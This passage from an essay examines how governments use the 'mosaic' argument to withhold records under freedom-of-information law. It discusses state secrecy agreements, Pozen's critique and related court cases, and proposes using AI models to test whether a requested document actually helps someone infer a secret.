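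A bill in North Dakota would have gone further by letting agencies revoke a company's permit if officials had signed an agreement with it. Governor Kelly Armstrong objected that it made little sense to punish a company for an official's violation, and that the state-owned bank needs to keep loan applicants' information confidential. The bill's supporters replied that the existing open records law has few consequences for those who break it. They said residents near Harwood had learned of a project six weeks before the company planned to start building.

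Banning the agreements may not end the secrecy. An investigation carried by WPR found that officials had signed agreements in four of seven large Wisconsin projects. There was secrecy in the other three even without agreements, and in one of them officials worked out of public view for months before the announcement. Tools that recover links can help the public here, since an agent that can match a roof to a drawing for a burglar could also help a reporter match a shell company to its owner.

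### Refusing to disclose because of the mosaic

Governments can also use the mosaic effect as a reason to refuse requests for information. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, regards the effect itself as uncontroversial. The dispute is over its use as an argument for withholding information. According to Just Security, the US government made this argument increasingly often after September 2001 when resisting Freedom of Information Act requests.

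David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised the practice in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He told WNYC Studios that the reasoning has a "limitless character", because almost any document could become dangerous when combined with another. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, since the government only has to say that unknown adversaries might use the information in unknown ways. This makes the argument attractive to an agency whose other reasons for refusing are weak.

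Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public and the press after the September 11 attacks. The court accepted, without examining individual cases, that details from the hearings might form a mosaic, and said it could not see the mosaic. Pozen asked why a court should be less able to see it than anyone else.

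Defenders of the mosaic argument reply that intelligence agencies, unlike judges, know what their adversaries are looking for. Pozen agreed that courts should defer to plausible claims but thought they should still check them. He knew of only one freedom-of-information case that the government had lost after making the mosaic argument. In that case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked how often the FBI had used warrants that let it search without immediately telling the target. The government said the totals would help adversaries adapt, but the judge examined that claim and ordered the totals released. Pozen pointed out that the government wins most national-security cases, so its record with the mosaic argument doesn't show that the argument itself sways judges.

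Capable models strengthen the government's case by making it more likely that somebody will combine the fragments. Simmons, a statistician at the US immigration enforcement agency, warns in the thesis *Leaving the FOIA Window Open* that requesters can use large requests and lawsuits to rebuild sensitive law-enforcement databases. Agencies can't easily screen for this, because the law doesn't require requesters to explain their purpose. Simmons proposes that agencies use AI to assess the risk before they release anything.

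Such a test could also limit refusals. An agency that makes the mosaic argument could show a judge, privately if necessary, how often several models infer the secret with and without the requested document. If the document makes no difference, the agency loses its main reason to withhold it. Rollings and Oard had a similar aim, since manual review is so expensive that much harmless material stays unreviewed and unreleased.

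The agency could still argue that a foreign intelligence service knows things the test left out, or that next year's models will do better. Both may be true, but the same could be said of any document, so Pozen's objection applies here too. A judge could reasonably ask the agency to name the kind of outside information it fears and rerun the test with that information included.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out how agencies apply the argument. A requester sued for the FBI's records on its use of mosaic theory, and the FBI won in the lower court. According to Justia's *Shapiro v. Department of Justice, No. 18-5123 (D.C. Cir. 2019)*, an appeals court partly overturned that ruling because the FBI had not adequately explained how it decided some files were irrelevant or how it knew it had destroyed others.
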